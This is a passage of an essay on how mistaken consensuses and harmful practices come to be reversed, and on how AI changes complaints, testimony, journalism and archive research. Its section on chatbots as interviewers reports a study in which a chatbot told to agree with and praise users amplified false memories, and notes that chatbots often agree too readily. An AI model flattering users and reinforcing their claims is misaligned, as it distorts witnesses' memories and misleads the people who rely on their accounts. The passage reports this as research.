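A mistaken consensus might last because nobody has the evidence against it, or because influential people disregard the evidence. The best-known collection of cases on this question concerns physical hazards. In 2001 the EU's European Environment Agency published histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. The editors asked each contributing specialist when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what the authorities did about it. *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter, reports that effective action often came many years or decades after the warning, and sometimes more than a century after.

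In many of these cases somebody had adequate information, but it did not reach the decision-makers in time, or they discounted it. The editors call it institutional ignorance when decision-makers don't know something that others in their society do, and societal ignorance when nobody knows it. Before 1974, when scientists proposed how CFCs could damage the ozone layer, nobody had warned of the danger.

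Mad cow disease falls between the two. British officials kept citing the lack of evidence of danger when hardly anyone was looking for it. Scientists identified the disease in 1986 but didn't start studying whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. That research eventually showed that they did. Ignoring a weak signal can therefore prevent people from finding a stronger one. Doctors likewise relied on lobotomy before anyone had compared it with doing nothing.

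Trials of established treatments suggest that evidence is missing more often than the hazard histories imply. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established treatment is no better than an older or lesser one, whether or not doctors stop using the established treatment. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of one leading journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2 percent) reversed the practice and 138 (38.0 percent) reaffirmed it.

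Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 trials. Setting aside 1,373 trials of new treatments leaves 1,644 trials of established ones. They counted 396 reversals, so the share was

396 / 1,644 ≈ 24 percent.

The two figures differ partly because the researchers read different journals and years. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of such studies, found shares ranging from 16 to 46 percent. None of these numbers is the share of all treatments that fail, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and editors may prefer surprising results. But most doctors who used the 396 practices were probably not ignoring a decisive trial, because nobody had run one.

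Who pays for the test also matters. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that companies were the sole funders of 9 percent of the reversal trials. Industry funded 35 to 49 percent of registered trials in roughly the same period. Companies mostly test new products, which may explain much of the difference, but a manufacturer also has little reason to pay for a trial that could show that its established product is useless.

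These findings apply only partly to moral beliefs. Everyone agreed that cancer was bad, so evidence that asbestos caused it was a reason to act. A randomized trial of sterilization in 1930 would have found that the operation worked, but not whether it was right to perform it. The medical and environmental studies are useful for examining the factual claims behind a moral consensus, such as the claim that pain patients rarely become addicted, and how slowly institutions react when such a claim turns out to be false. But we can't use 24 or 40 percent to estimate how many moral beliefs are wrong, because there is no agreed outcome to measure.

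In the eight consensuses, influential people mostly ignored the evidence or did not look for it. The day-care prosecutions are a partial exception, because psychologists had not yet tested interviews like those at McMartin.

### How many warnings are false

Officials who ignore a warning look foolish only if it turns out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of the series, explains that editors and advisers chose its cases. In most cases in both volumes, the warnings were sound. For the first volume, the editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

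The second volume therefore includes a study of alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

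- the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to allow food irradiation
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

In about a third of the 88 cases, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third of the cases, scientists had not settled the matter. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

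Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but their count supports this only weakly. Most of their 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation, so the result mainly shows that the critics chose poor examples. If every undecided case proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to about 33. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the scare led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. The day-care panic would probably not count either, because prosecutors are not regulators. A proper estimate would need a list of all the warnings officials received in some period, including those since forgotten.

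### Whether one channel was enough

No reversal in the table clearly resulted from only one channel. This proves little, because historians record much of what happened before a reversal, whether or not it was necessary. Research on corporate fraud has a larger sample. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. No type of actor revealed more than 20 percent of them. An earlier version (2007) attributes 19 percent to employees, 16 percent to industry regulators, 14 percent each to the media and auditors, and 6 percent to the federal agency that polices such fraud.

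A country that relied on only one of these groups would miss most frauds. But the figures do not show that any particular fraud needed more than one channel to be exposed, since a single employee may have been enough. Fraud is also an easy case, because people already condemn it, whereas North Carolina's officials could read Elaine Riddick's file and think they had done the right thing.

A mistaken moral consensus usually ends only when someone proves the harm, someone the powerful cannot ignore raises it, and the people who depend on the practice have a way to give it up. One channel rarely does all three. Hooker had good evidence in 1957, but psychiatrists could ignore it until protesters disrupted their meetings. Lobotomy's critics included eminent doctors, but they had no other treatment to offer. Riddick could make the state answer her in court, but the records that would have shown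 the scale of the programme were closed.

A single signal can be enough when everything else is already in place, and two cases come close to showing this. Crime figures convinced government researchers that the superpredators were not coming, partly because a forecast is easy to abandon, but the figures were not enough to change the sentencing laws. The Tuskegee study ended about four months after a newspaper exposed it. Jean Heller's report did not have to change readers' values, and Peter Buxtun had already supplied the documents.

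Buxtun also illustrates the importance of insiders, which the six accounts leave out. He worked for the agency that ran the study, Karl Grunewald worked for the Swedish state, and John Fryer was a psychiatrist. Insiders know where the evidence is and are harder for their colleagues to dismiss. But Dyck and colleagues found that employees who exposed fraud mostly seemed to end up worse off. The exceptions were employees who could use an American law that lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and receive a reward, and no such reward existed for a nurse who objected to lobotomies.

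### Past wrongs and present ones

The newspapers that exposed sterilization in Sweden and North Carolina had the easier task, because the practice had already ended and the public disapproved of it.

Drug regulators, by contrast, have to stop harm while it is happening. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. For 71 percent of these drugs, the best evidence for withdrawal was reports about individual patients. Regulators could act on such weak evidence because they had legal powers and did not have to win over the public first.

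Even so, the median delay between the first published report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years overall, and three for drugs launched after 1960. Doctors reported side effects sooner for newer drugs, but quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals, which suggests that earlier detection may not be enough. The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it cannot show how many harmful drugs stayed on sale or how many withdrawals were mistakes.

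The swine flu campaign, which Hansen and Tickner describe in detail, shows what can go wrong when officials act on weak evidence. In January 1976, a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. Officials had respectable reasons for alarm, because the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and they believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, which led to some deaths.

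One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The minutes record no real discussion of this. The director of the CDC apparently thought distributing stored vaccine would take too long. His concern was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the flu vaccine had been used before massive outbreaks began.

How quickly officials should act depends partly on whether they can undo a mistake. A regulator that withdraws a drug can put it back on sale if the warning proves false, although patients may suffer without it in the meantime. Kelly Michaels could not get back the five years she spent in prison before a court overturned her conviction.

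Exposing a past wrong can still do some good. For example, a call from the Winston-Salem Journal led Larry Womble to get North Carolina's sterilization law repealed.

### How to find out which channel mattered

None of these sequences proves that a channel caused a reversal. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) challenge the popular theory that moral progress happens because many people reason their way to better beliefs. They argue that to establish such a causal claim, a researcher must show that the supposed cause and the change occur together, that the cause comes first, and that no third factor produced both. Because this theory is about individual reasoning, the cause and the change must also occur in the same people. A country may become better informed and more tolerant in the same decade even if the people who became better informed are not the ones who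 became more tolerant. Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with the data needed to test the theory properly.

In all six accounts, it is hard to tell what caused what. Maciej Zaremba's articles came before Sweden's inquiry, but growing doubts about the welfare state came before both and may have contributed to them. In the United States, gay people coming out may have made others more tolerant, but greater tolerance also made it easier to come out.

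A better approach is to compare places that shared a consensus but differed in one channel. Lobotomy is a rough example because the Soviet Union, which had no independent press or courts, banned it before there was a drug to replace it. Soviet doctors began using lobotomy in 1944. *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017) reports that Soviet psychiatrists defended it much as Western ones did, as a last resort that made patients more manageable and let some return to work. Their opponents thought the injury to the brain mattered more than the change in behaviour. The dispute became political in the late 1940s. Lichterman's *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?* reports that a letter in the Communist Party newspaper Pravda attacked the operation as pseudoscientific before the health ministry banned it on 9 December 1950.

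That same year, *Prefrontal Lobotomy* (Goldstein, 1950), an article in Scientific American, also warned Americans about the operation's effects on patients' mental capacities, but surgeons kept performing it. So neither a free press nor independent courts were strictly necessary to end lobotomy. But the Soviet method was not a reliable way to find errors. Two years earlier, the same government had suppressed genetics, which was sound science, in favour of a theory that suited its ideology.

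Drugs allow comparisons on a larger scale, because the same product is often sold in many countries. Of the 462 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, a study of 95 drugs linked to deaths, found 16 that stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. African countries, many of which have weak regulators, withdrew 63 of the 462 drugs, while European countries withdrew 309. The difference looks like the effect of a missing channel, though companies may never have sold some of the drugs in Africa.

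The cleanest comparisons come from chance events that strengthen a channel in some places and not others. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, and its clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, had to find new auditors. Reporters and investors also started watching these companies closely. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

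Suppose fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If investigators then uncovered earlier fraud at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients but only 1 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny was catching at most a third of it, and less if the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients also missed some. The actual best estimate was also about a third, with a range of 24 to 45 percent. These were mostly alleged frauds that never reached a verdict, but the method can estimate how many frauds went undetected, which a list of known scandals cannot do.

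A researcher could try something similar with sterilization by comparing American states that ran similar programmes but differed in whether outsiders could read the files. The most useful cases would be those where the difference was accidental, such as a fire that destroyed the records, because officials who choose to open an archive may already be ashamed of what is in it. But most of the programmes had ended before anyone asked to see the files, so even these cases would show only whether open files lead to earlier apologies.

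Theories of moral change rarely use such comparisons, and many, including those of Anderson, Brown and Pleasants, rely heavily on the abolition of slavery. In Britain, the campaign against the slave trade coincided with the spread of wage labour, the aftermath of the American Revolution, a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue and a long war with France. We cannot separate the effects of these causes by studying this case alone, so each theorist can find support in it. A single case can still refute the claim that some channel is always necessary. The Soviet ban, for example, refutes the claim that substitutes are always necessary.

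Denmark was an absolute monarchy with no mass campaign against the slave trade, yet in 1792 it decided to end its trade from 1803, four years before Britain ended its own. A royal commission had relied on the same argument as the British abolitionists, that better treatment of enslaved people would make new captives unnecessary. This is evidence against Anderson's view that correction has to come from below, but it isn't independent evidence, because the British campaign had led the commission to expect that Britain would soon abolish its trade.

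## Does AI help or hinder testimony and reporting?

None of the evidence that ended the eight consensuses passed through a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Later evidence will have to pass through AI-mediated discourse, meaning public discussion in which AI systems draft, summarize, select, translate or answer much of what people read and write. People can now get free help from AI in putting a grievance into words, whether the grievance is real or invented.

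### Complaints written with AI

AI could help people who struggle to file a valid complaint. India's national consumer helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in 2023–24. Indian authorities often reject complaints that are filed in the wrong jurisdiction or miss a legal requirement. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps consumers understand the law, prepares their letters and forms, and guides them through the next steps if a company refuses.

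The best evidence on whether such help works comes from the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, forwards people's complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies. Until August 2026 it also published the text if the writer agreed. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1.13 million of these complaints through a program that detects machine-written text. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if the program scored it at least 99 percent. By that strict test, the AI-written share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8 percent in March 2024.

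*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates, without classifying individual complaints, that 17.7 percent of all complaint text in August 2024 came from AI. The two figures measure different things, and both are more than two years old.

Early AI use in these complaints was highest in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home. Liang and colleagues found that by late 2024, complaints from areas with fewer graduates contained slightly more AI text than those from elsewhere (19.9 percent against 17.4 percent), although new technology usually reaches educated people first. Complaints from highly urban areas still contained much more AI text than the rest (18.2 percent against 10.9 percent). These are averages for whole areas, so they don't show which residents used AI.

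Companies gave relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3 percent of the AI-written cases and 39.9 percent of the others. People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues looked for factors that affect the use of AI but not the merits of a complaint. They chose how many households in the writer's postal district had internet access and how many residents spoke another language at home. Both predicted AI use after 2022. Before ChatGPT existed, neither predicted whether a complaint succeeded, which suggests they affect success only through AI. On this basis, using AI raised the chance of relief by about 6.9 percentage points. The people who chose to use it also seem to have been those who would otherwise have done worse.

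The researchers then had ChatGPT edit real complaints without changing the facts. They asked 303 people who had worked in finance to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher. In another experiment, where the edited and original versions were the same length, the difference was 0.17.

This is good news for people who write badly, but it is weaker evidence that AI will expose errors, since the raters were responding to better prose and the evidence was the same. The benefit should last if clear writing helps busy readers see what happened, but it will disappear once everybody uses AI if edited complaints do better only because they stand out from the others. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because each rater saw a mixture of edited and unedited complaints.

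Relief also goes only to the person who receives it, so a bank that refunds one customer's fee can go on charging everyone else. And a better letter helps only if the reader is willing to be persuaded. George Mallory's letter was misspelled, but Albert Priddy understood it and still threatened to have Mallory arrested.

A chatbot could help most when somebody has suffered a recognized wrong but doesn't know its name. Today it would tell a woman in Carmita Wood's position within seconds that her experience counts as sexual harassment and that the law forbids it. In 1974 the term was not in circulation, and a chatbot trained on the writing of the time would probably have suggested "personal reasons" too. Wood and the other women at Cornell found the concept by comparing their experiences. A chatbot that gives each person a good private answer might make such comparisons less likely, unless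 it also puts people in touch with each other.

### Finding the other witnesses

AI can make it easier to find what witnesses said in archived recordings. Between 1994 and the early 2000s, the foundation that Steven Spielberg set up after making *Schindler's List* recorded interviews with nearly 52,000 survivors and witnesses of the Holocaust, in 32 languages. The recordings last about 116,000 hours and would take roughly 40 years to hear at eight hours a day. From 2001, the MALACH project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, developed speech recognition for the collection, which was difficult because many of the speakers were old, had strong accents, switched languages or wept. Researchers in Prague can now search many of the Czech and English interviews for a spoken word and go straight to the moment when a survivor says it.

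This search tool helps historians corroborate accounts of the Holocaust, though nobody needed it to learn that the Holocaust had happened. A historian can look for everyone who mentions a particular village or guard, and may find two people who never met but describe the same event. Thomas Clarkson searched ship after ship for a single sailor for much the same purpose. Survivors had already made their testimony available, and the tool makes it more likely that somebody will hear the relevant minute.

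### When complaints become too cheap

The opposing view is that AI makes complaints less credible by making them easier to write. When a detailed letter took an evening to write, the effort was some evidence that the writer was serious. Now anyone can produce a hundred such letters in an afternoon, and an official who knows this has an excuse to ignore all detailed letters.

Something like this may be happening at the CFPB. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, and 88 percent of them concerned credit reports, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In June 2026 the CFPB attributed the growth to the overlapping effects of credit-repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that act on a person's behalf, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise their customers' credit scores. It said it could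 not rely on the data to reflect consumers' real experiences unless it fixed such problems. The three big credit bureaus say firms and AI bots have flooded the system with "meritless" complaints, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, answers that people complain because their credit reports contain so many mistakes.

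The agency's figures partly support both sides. The credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with relief other than money, which can mean correcting or deleting an entry, up from 1.3 million the year before. They would be unlikely to do this if nearly all the new complaints were invented, although a bureau might sometimes delete an accurate entry because that is cheaper than arguing. But relief grew by about 60 percent while complaints about credit reports doubled, so the share that succeeded probably fell. The bureaus had also been using the agency's categories inconsistently.

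AI made complaints easier to write and contributed to a flood of them. The CFPB responded by making complaints harder to submit. People who create an account must now verify an email address and mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. A notice tells people to take their dispute to the credit bureau first. The agency is also considering letting companies send back complaints from users who appear to be abusing the process. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026), advocates fear that people with genuine grievances will give up.

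In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints. According to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026), the agency's reasons were that the accounts are unverified, one-sided, only negative and unrepresentative. All of this was equally true before ChatGPT, and it is true of most testimony, including that of Clarkson's sailors. *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (Jacobs, 2026) notes that corporations had criticized the system for years. So AI was not a major cause of this decision.

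Joel Jacobs, a data reporter at ProPublica, had repeatedly used the published complaints to find stories. He valued reading people's frustration in their own words, which could point to larger trends. Even if publication had continued, AI editing would have removed some of that frustration, because a chatbot asked for a professional tone will take out anger as well as correct spelling.

### The liar's dividend

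If anyone can fake evidence, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people read a report of it and others watched the video. Some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that falsely claimed the story was fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for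 and donate to the politician.

The lie worked against written reports. In the two experiments that also used video, it raised support by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the report was written, depending on the experiment and the version of the lie. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of readers who saw no response said that they would not support the politician, and the lie cut this to between 32 and 34 percent. It also worked better than an apology. The lie mostly failed when the report was a video. Neither version raised support in February 2021, and in November 2022 only the version that blamed opponents did, by 0.14 standard deviations, while the version about uncertainty again had no effect.

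This result is too old to be reassuring, because both video experiments ended before AI tools could make a realistic clip from a typed sentence. Even between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes (fake videos made with AI) fell from 22 to 8 percent. Schiff and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the change, and the elections that had just taken place are another. The comparison between text and video is also a little uneven, because the politician called the video a deepfake but only denied that the written story was true.

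AI may not be responsible for the whole liar's dividend, the support politicians gain by falsely calling a true story fake. Such claims worked at least as well as simple denials, but politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes. The claims did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, so some participants may have supported the politician for other reasons, such as party loyalty. They did not generally lower trust in the media either. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

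The finding about text matters more for victims because most complaints and memoirs are written. Written testimony faced similar attacks long before AI. In 1792, two London newspapers tried to discredit Olaudah Equiano's book. An accused institution will find it much harder to disown records it holds itself. Sweden's government could not call the sterilization files forgeries because they were its own.

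### Chatbots as interviewers

The techniques that produced false accusations in the day-care cases could reappear in software. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four groups. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

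One group answered on a form, and another answered a chatbot that asked the questions in order. The last group talked to a language model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with the person and reinforce their answers. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot agreed that there was one, added that the footage might show the robbers' car and faces, and praised the person's attention to detail. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

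| Interview | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to the agreeable chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not interviewed, and 1.7 times as many as people who filled in the form. A week later, they were still more confident in their false memories than the uninterviewed group. But the gap in false memories had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the uninterviewed group made more mistakes as time passed.

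The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the paper-style form. The extra harm therefore came from the agreement and praise, which a human interviewer can also give. A police force could instruct a chatbot to ask only open questions and never comment on the answers, and it might then do better than a tired detective. Chan and colleagues did not test such a chatbot, but they show what can happen with one designed to please, and ordinary chatbots often agree with their users too readily. Someone who spends an hour working out with a chatbot what a landlord or doctor did to them has, in effect, been interviewed before anyone else hears the story.

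AI could also weaken testimony by suggesting the same claims to many people, which no single conversation would reveal. Millions of people now use a handful of chatbots, so their accounts may be no more independent than the ritual abuse reports in the Goodman survey, most of which came from a few clinicians. If five hundred patients describe the same side effect in similar words, an investigator needs to know whether they noticed it themselves or the same chatbot suggested it to all of them. Notes and messages written before a person consulted a chatbot will be better evidence than the polished complaint.

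### Readers who no longer click

Journalists depend on readers, many of whom used to arrive through Google. Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of searches that showed a summary and 15 percent of those that did not. When a summary appeared, they clicked on a source inside it about 1 percent of the time.

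Google searches sent 33 percent fewer readers to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The 280 media executives in the same report expected search traffic to fall another 43 percent over three years. Chatbots have not replaced those readers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sent publishers more than three times as many readers in December 2025 as a year before, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1 percent of referrals.

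It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) also reports that search referrals were down only 21 percent since May 2023. If both figures are right, traffic must have risen by about 18 percent before it fell by a third. The fall started from November 2024, the month of an American presidential election. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, which published the data, observed that Google had mostly kept AI summaries out of hard-news searches, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*. A recipe site may therefore lose more traffic than an investigative newsroom.

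Total readership has fallen less than search traffic. Weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell about 6 percent, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which Chartbeat considers a normal fluctuation. More readers now come directly or through apps and email. But small publishers lost 60 percent of their search referrals, while large ones lost 22 percent, according to Briefly's *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*. Small publishers are also less likely to persuade millions of people to install their apps.

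Many of the newspapers that might have reported local wrongs have already closed. Researchers at Northwestern University counted 136 American newspapers that closed in the year to autumn 2025, and 213 counties with no local news source. The decline began before AI, as newspapers have been losing advertising to the internet for more than twenty years, but AI may speed it up.

An AI summary can spread the findings of one investigation while making the next one harder to fund. Someone who reads three sentences about a newspaper's findings above the search results learns of them, perhaps for the first time. But the newspaper that spent months on the story earns no subscription or advertising money from that reader, and may not be able to afford another investigation. The damage would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the investigations that editors never commissioned.

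### Records too long to read

AI also makes some investigations much less work. For "Missing in Chicago", two small nonprofit newsrooms, the Invisible Institute and City Bureau, examined how the city's police treated reports of missing people, many of them black women and girls. They had thousands of files on complaints against officers from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers labelled a sample, and the Invisible Institute used their labels to train a program to classify the rest. The program found 54 allegations about missing-person cases, which the reporters combined with interviews with families. The series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024.

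The families had complained at the time, so their signals had been available for at least eight years. A clerk who handled one complaint about a missing daughter would have had no reason to think of the other 53, but the program made it possible for somebody to see the pattern.

A larger project followed in California, where a 2018 law had opened many previously secret police records. In August 2025 universities and news organizations released a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages on some 12,000 cases of misconduct or serious force. They had used AI to help organize the records. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them all. Maija Runcis spent years on a far smaller task, going through the Swedish medical board's files.

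But people had to get the records first. In California that took a new law and then years of requests to hundreds of agencies. North Carolina's sterilization files were closed, and software would not have given anyone access to them. Someone also has to check what the program finds, because a model that misreads one page in a hundred would misread 15,000 pages in a collection of this size. A reporter who accuses a named officer based on a misread page could do serious harm.

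Newsrooms and the institutions they report on both have these tools. Liang and colleagues attribute up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases to AI, a larger share than in consumer complaints. An institution can now answer every accusation at length and at almost no cost, which gives reporters at small papers more to read.

### Whether readers discount machine-written complaints

AI makes more signals available, because it helps more people write usable complaints and makes more old records searchable. Whether people with influence hear more of them depends largely on how officials and editors treat text they suspect a machine wrote, and there is little evidence on this. Shin and colleagues found that companies gave more relief to AI-written complaints up to March 2024, when many employees may not have recognized AI writing. The researchers could not observe who read each complaint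 or how readers' opinions of such writing changed.

An experiment could test whether readers discount complaints that seem to be written by AI. Researchers would send complaint offices and newspaper tip lines matched accounts of the same facts, some in a person's own rough words, some polished by AI without obvious signs of it, and some plainly written by a chatbot. If the third group got fewer replies than the second, the apparent author would be the reason. The recipients would have to agree in advance to take part, because otherwise the researchers would add to the flood of invented complaints.

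AI may soon read people's complaints as well as help write them. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines whether AI systems that decide bank complaints treat the same facts differently when the wording changes. A system that favours a certain style would give an advantage to people whose chatbot happens to write that way.

Evidence that readers discount AI-written complaints would not show that they are wrong to do so. To test that, an agency would need to investigate a random sample of complaints properly and compare how often the AI-written ones and the others turned out to be true. If the AI-written ones were false much more often, readers would be right to trust them less. If they were equally accurate, ignoring them would be close to what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, and it would most harm people who use AI because they write English badly.

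Outsiders can no longer do much of this with the complaints they learned the most from. Both American studies relied on complaint text that the CFPB published, and the agency has since stopped publishing it. Only the agency and the companies can check whether AI still helps with complaints written since then.

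## Does AI open or close the record in statistics and courts?

The CFPB could stop publishing complaints because publishing them had been its own decision. In a lawsuit, discovery can force a company to hand over its files, and it has produced more pages than anyone can read. The University of California, San Francisco holds about 150 million pages of tobacco, opioid and other industry documents, most of them from lawsuits. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take one person about 2,500 years of full-time work.

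### Searching the industry archives

In *OIDA-QA*, Shen, Wingenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions about documents in the opioid archive. Software first turns each scanned page into text. A program called the Page Finder then converts the question and every page into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages on the same subject. It picks the pages whose lists are closest to the question's and adds neighbouring pages until it reaches the language model's input limit. The model writes an answer and cites the page it used, so a reader can check one page instead of the whole document.

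In tests on 10,000 documents, the version that cited pages most often did so in 88.5 percent of its answers, and 97.6 percent of those citations were right. The share of all answers with a correct page was therefore

0.885 × 0.976 ≈ 86 percent,

compared with about 57 percent for the most basic version.

The test was easier than a real investigation. Another AI model, GPT-4o, wrote the questions and the reference answers from the documents, so every question had an answer on a known page. The system also works on a document the user has already chosen, whereas a reporter who wants to know what Purdue's managers said about addiction in 1997 would first have to find the right document among millions.

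CLARA, a similar tool from the University of Oxford, searches a whole collection of more than 1,100 fossil fuel documents. It finds passages that match a question's meaning or share its key terms, then merges and re-ranks the results. A language model reads the top results, can search again or open a complete document, and writes an answer with page citations. Franta, Patakota and Rutherford used CLARA in *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels* to study what oil companies knew about damage to coral reefs. Searching by meaning helped because early documents often discussed ocean acidification as carbonate chemistry, which a keyword search could easily miss.

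The best find was a confidential Shell report, completed in 1986, that said "massive deaths of organisms" were not unrealistic near coasts. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Two of the Exxon documents concern carbon dioxide that the company considered pumping into the sea from a single gas field. Government scientists spoke about reefs at a 1988 conference that industry groups co-sponsored, but this doesn't show that anyone at an oil company took in what they said.

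Franta and colleagues checked the cited sources by hand, which catches false positives but not documents that CLARA overlooked. They began by asking CLARA to find where companies had "internally acknowledged" the harm, which is a leading question. Such a question can affect which documents an AI system selects and how it describes them, although it can't change the documents themselves, whereas leading questions did change the McMartin children's accounts.

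In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe a much larger tool of the same name that covers the San Francisco library and several other archives. It runs on the language model Claude, but a simple non-AI script compares each quotation with the source text and removes any that do not match. In their tests, INDRA invented none of 3,643 quotations. Given the same documents, Claude without these safeguards credited 5 to 9 percent of real quotations to the wrong document, while INDRA miscredited about half a percent.

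A genuine quotation can still mislead. After a 1970 rule change widened discovery, cigarette companies began requiring guarded language in memos because they realized outsiders might read them. Akselrad and Proctor found that INDRA sometimes takes such language at face value. In one session it summarized Exxon's employee magazines as showing that the company had taken climate science seriously, although those magazines had called global warming a scare. Proctor testifies for plaintiffs against cigarette makers, so he is not a neutral judge of what companies meant, but his concern applies to any archive whose writers expected a lawsuit. The Swedish officials who recorded sterilizations presumably did not expect a reporter to read their files. Managers may write fewer candid emails if they know software can search all of them.

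### Documents that are still sealed

AI can read quickly, but only what somebody has released. West Virginia's evidence against Purdue stayed under seal after the 2004 settlement, so nobody outside the case could have learned anything from it.

Even when a company agrees to disclose documents, publication takes time, partly because archivists have to remove personal information. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *March 2025 Updates* (2025) describes adding one opioid collection in monthly batches, with over 220,000 documents in the latest. A proposed settlement with Purdue and the Sackler family would add more than 30 million. Akselrad and Proctor report that only tens of thousands of pages of internal fossil fuel documents are public, though they expect lawsuits to release millions more. Disclosure can also end, as it may have with the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, which a court had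 ordered to keep publishing litigation documents for fifteen years. The order expired in 2021, and the company added no documents to its website in 2023 or 2024.

AI's faster reading may help most in lawsuits, where lawyers receive documents years before the public does. Patakota, who developed CLARA, says in *Climate law* (2025), from Oxford's Smith School, that the volume of material has often hindered efforts to hold companies accountable. A small law firm that can find a damaging memo before its money runs out has less reason to accept a poor settlement, though a settlement may still keep the memo secret.

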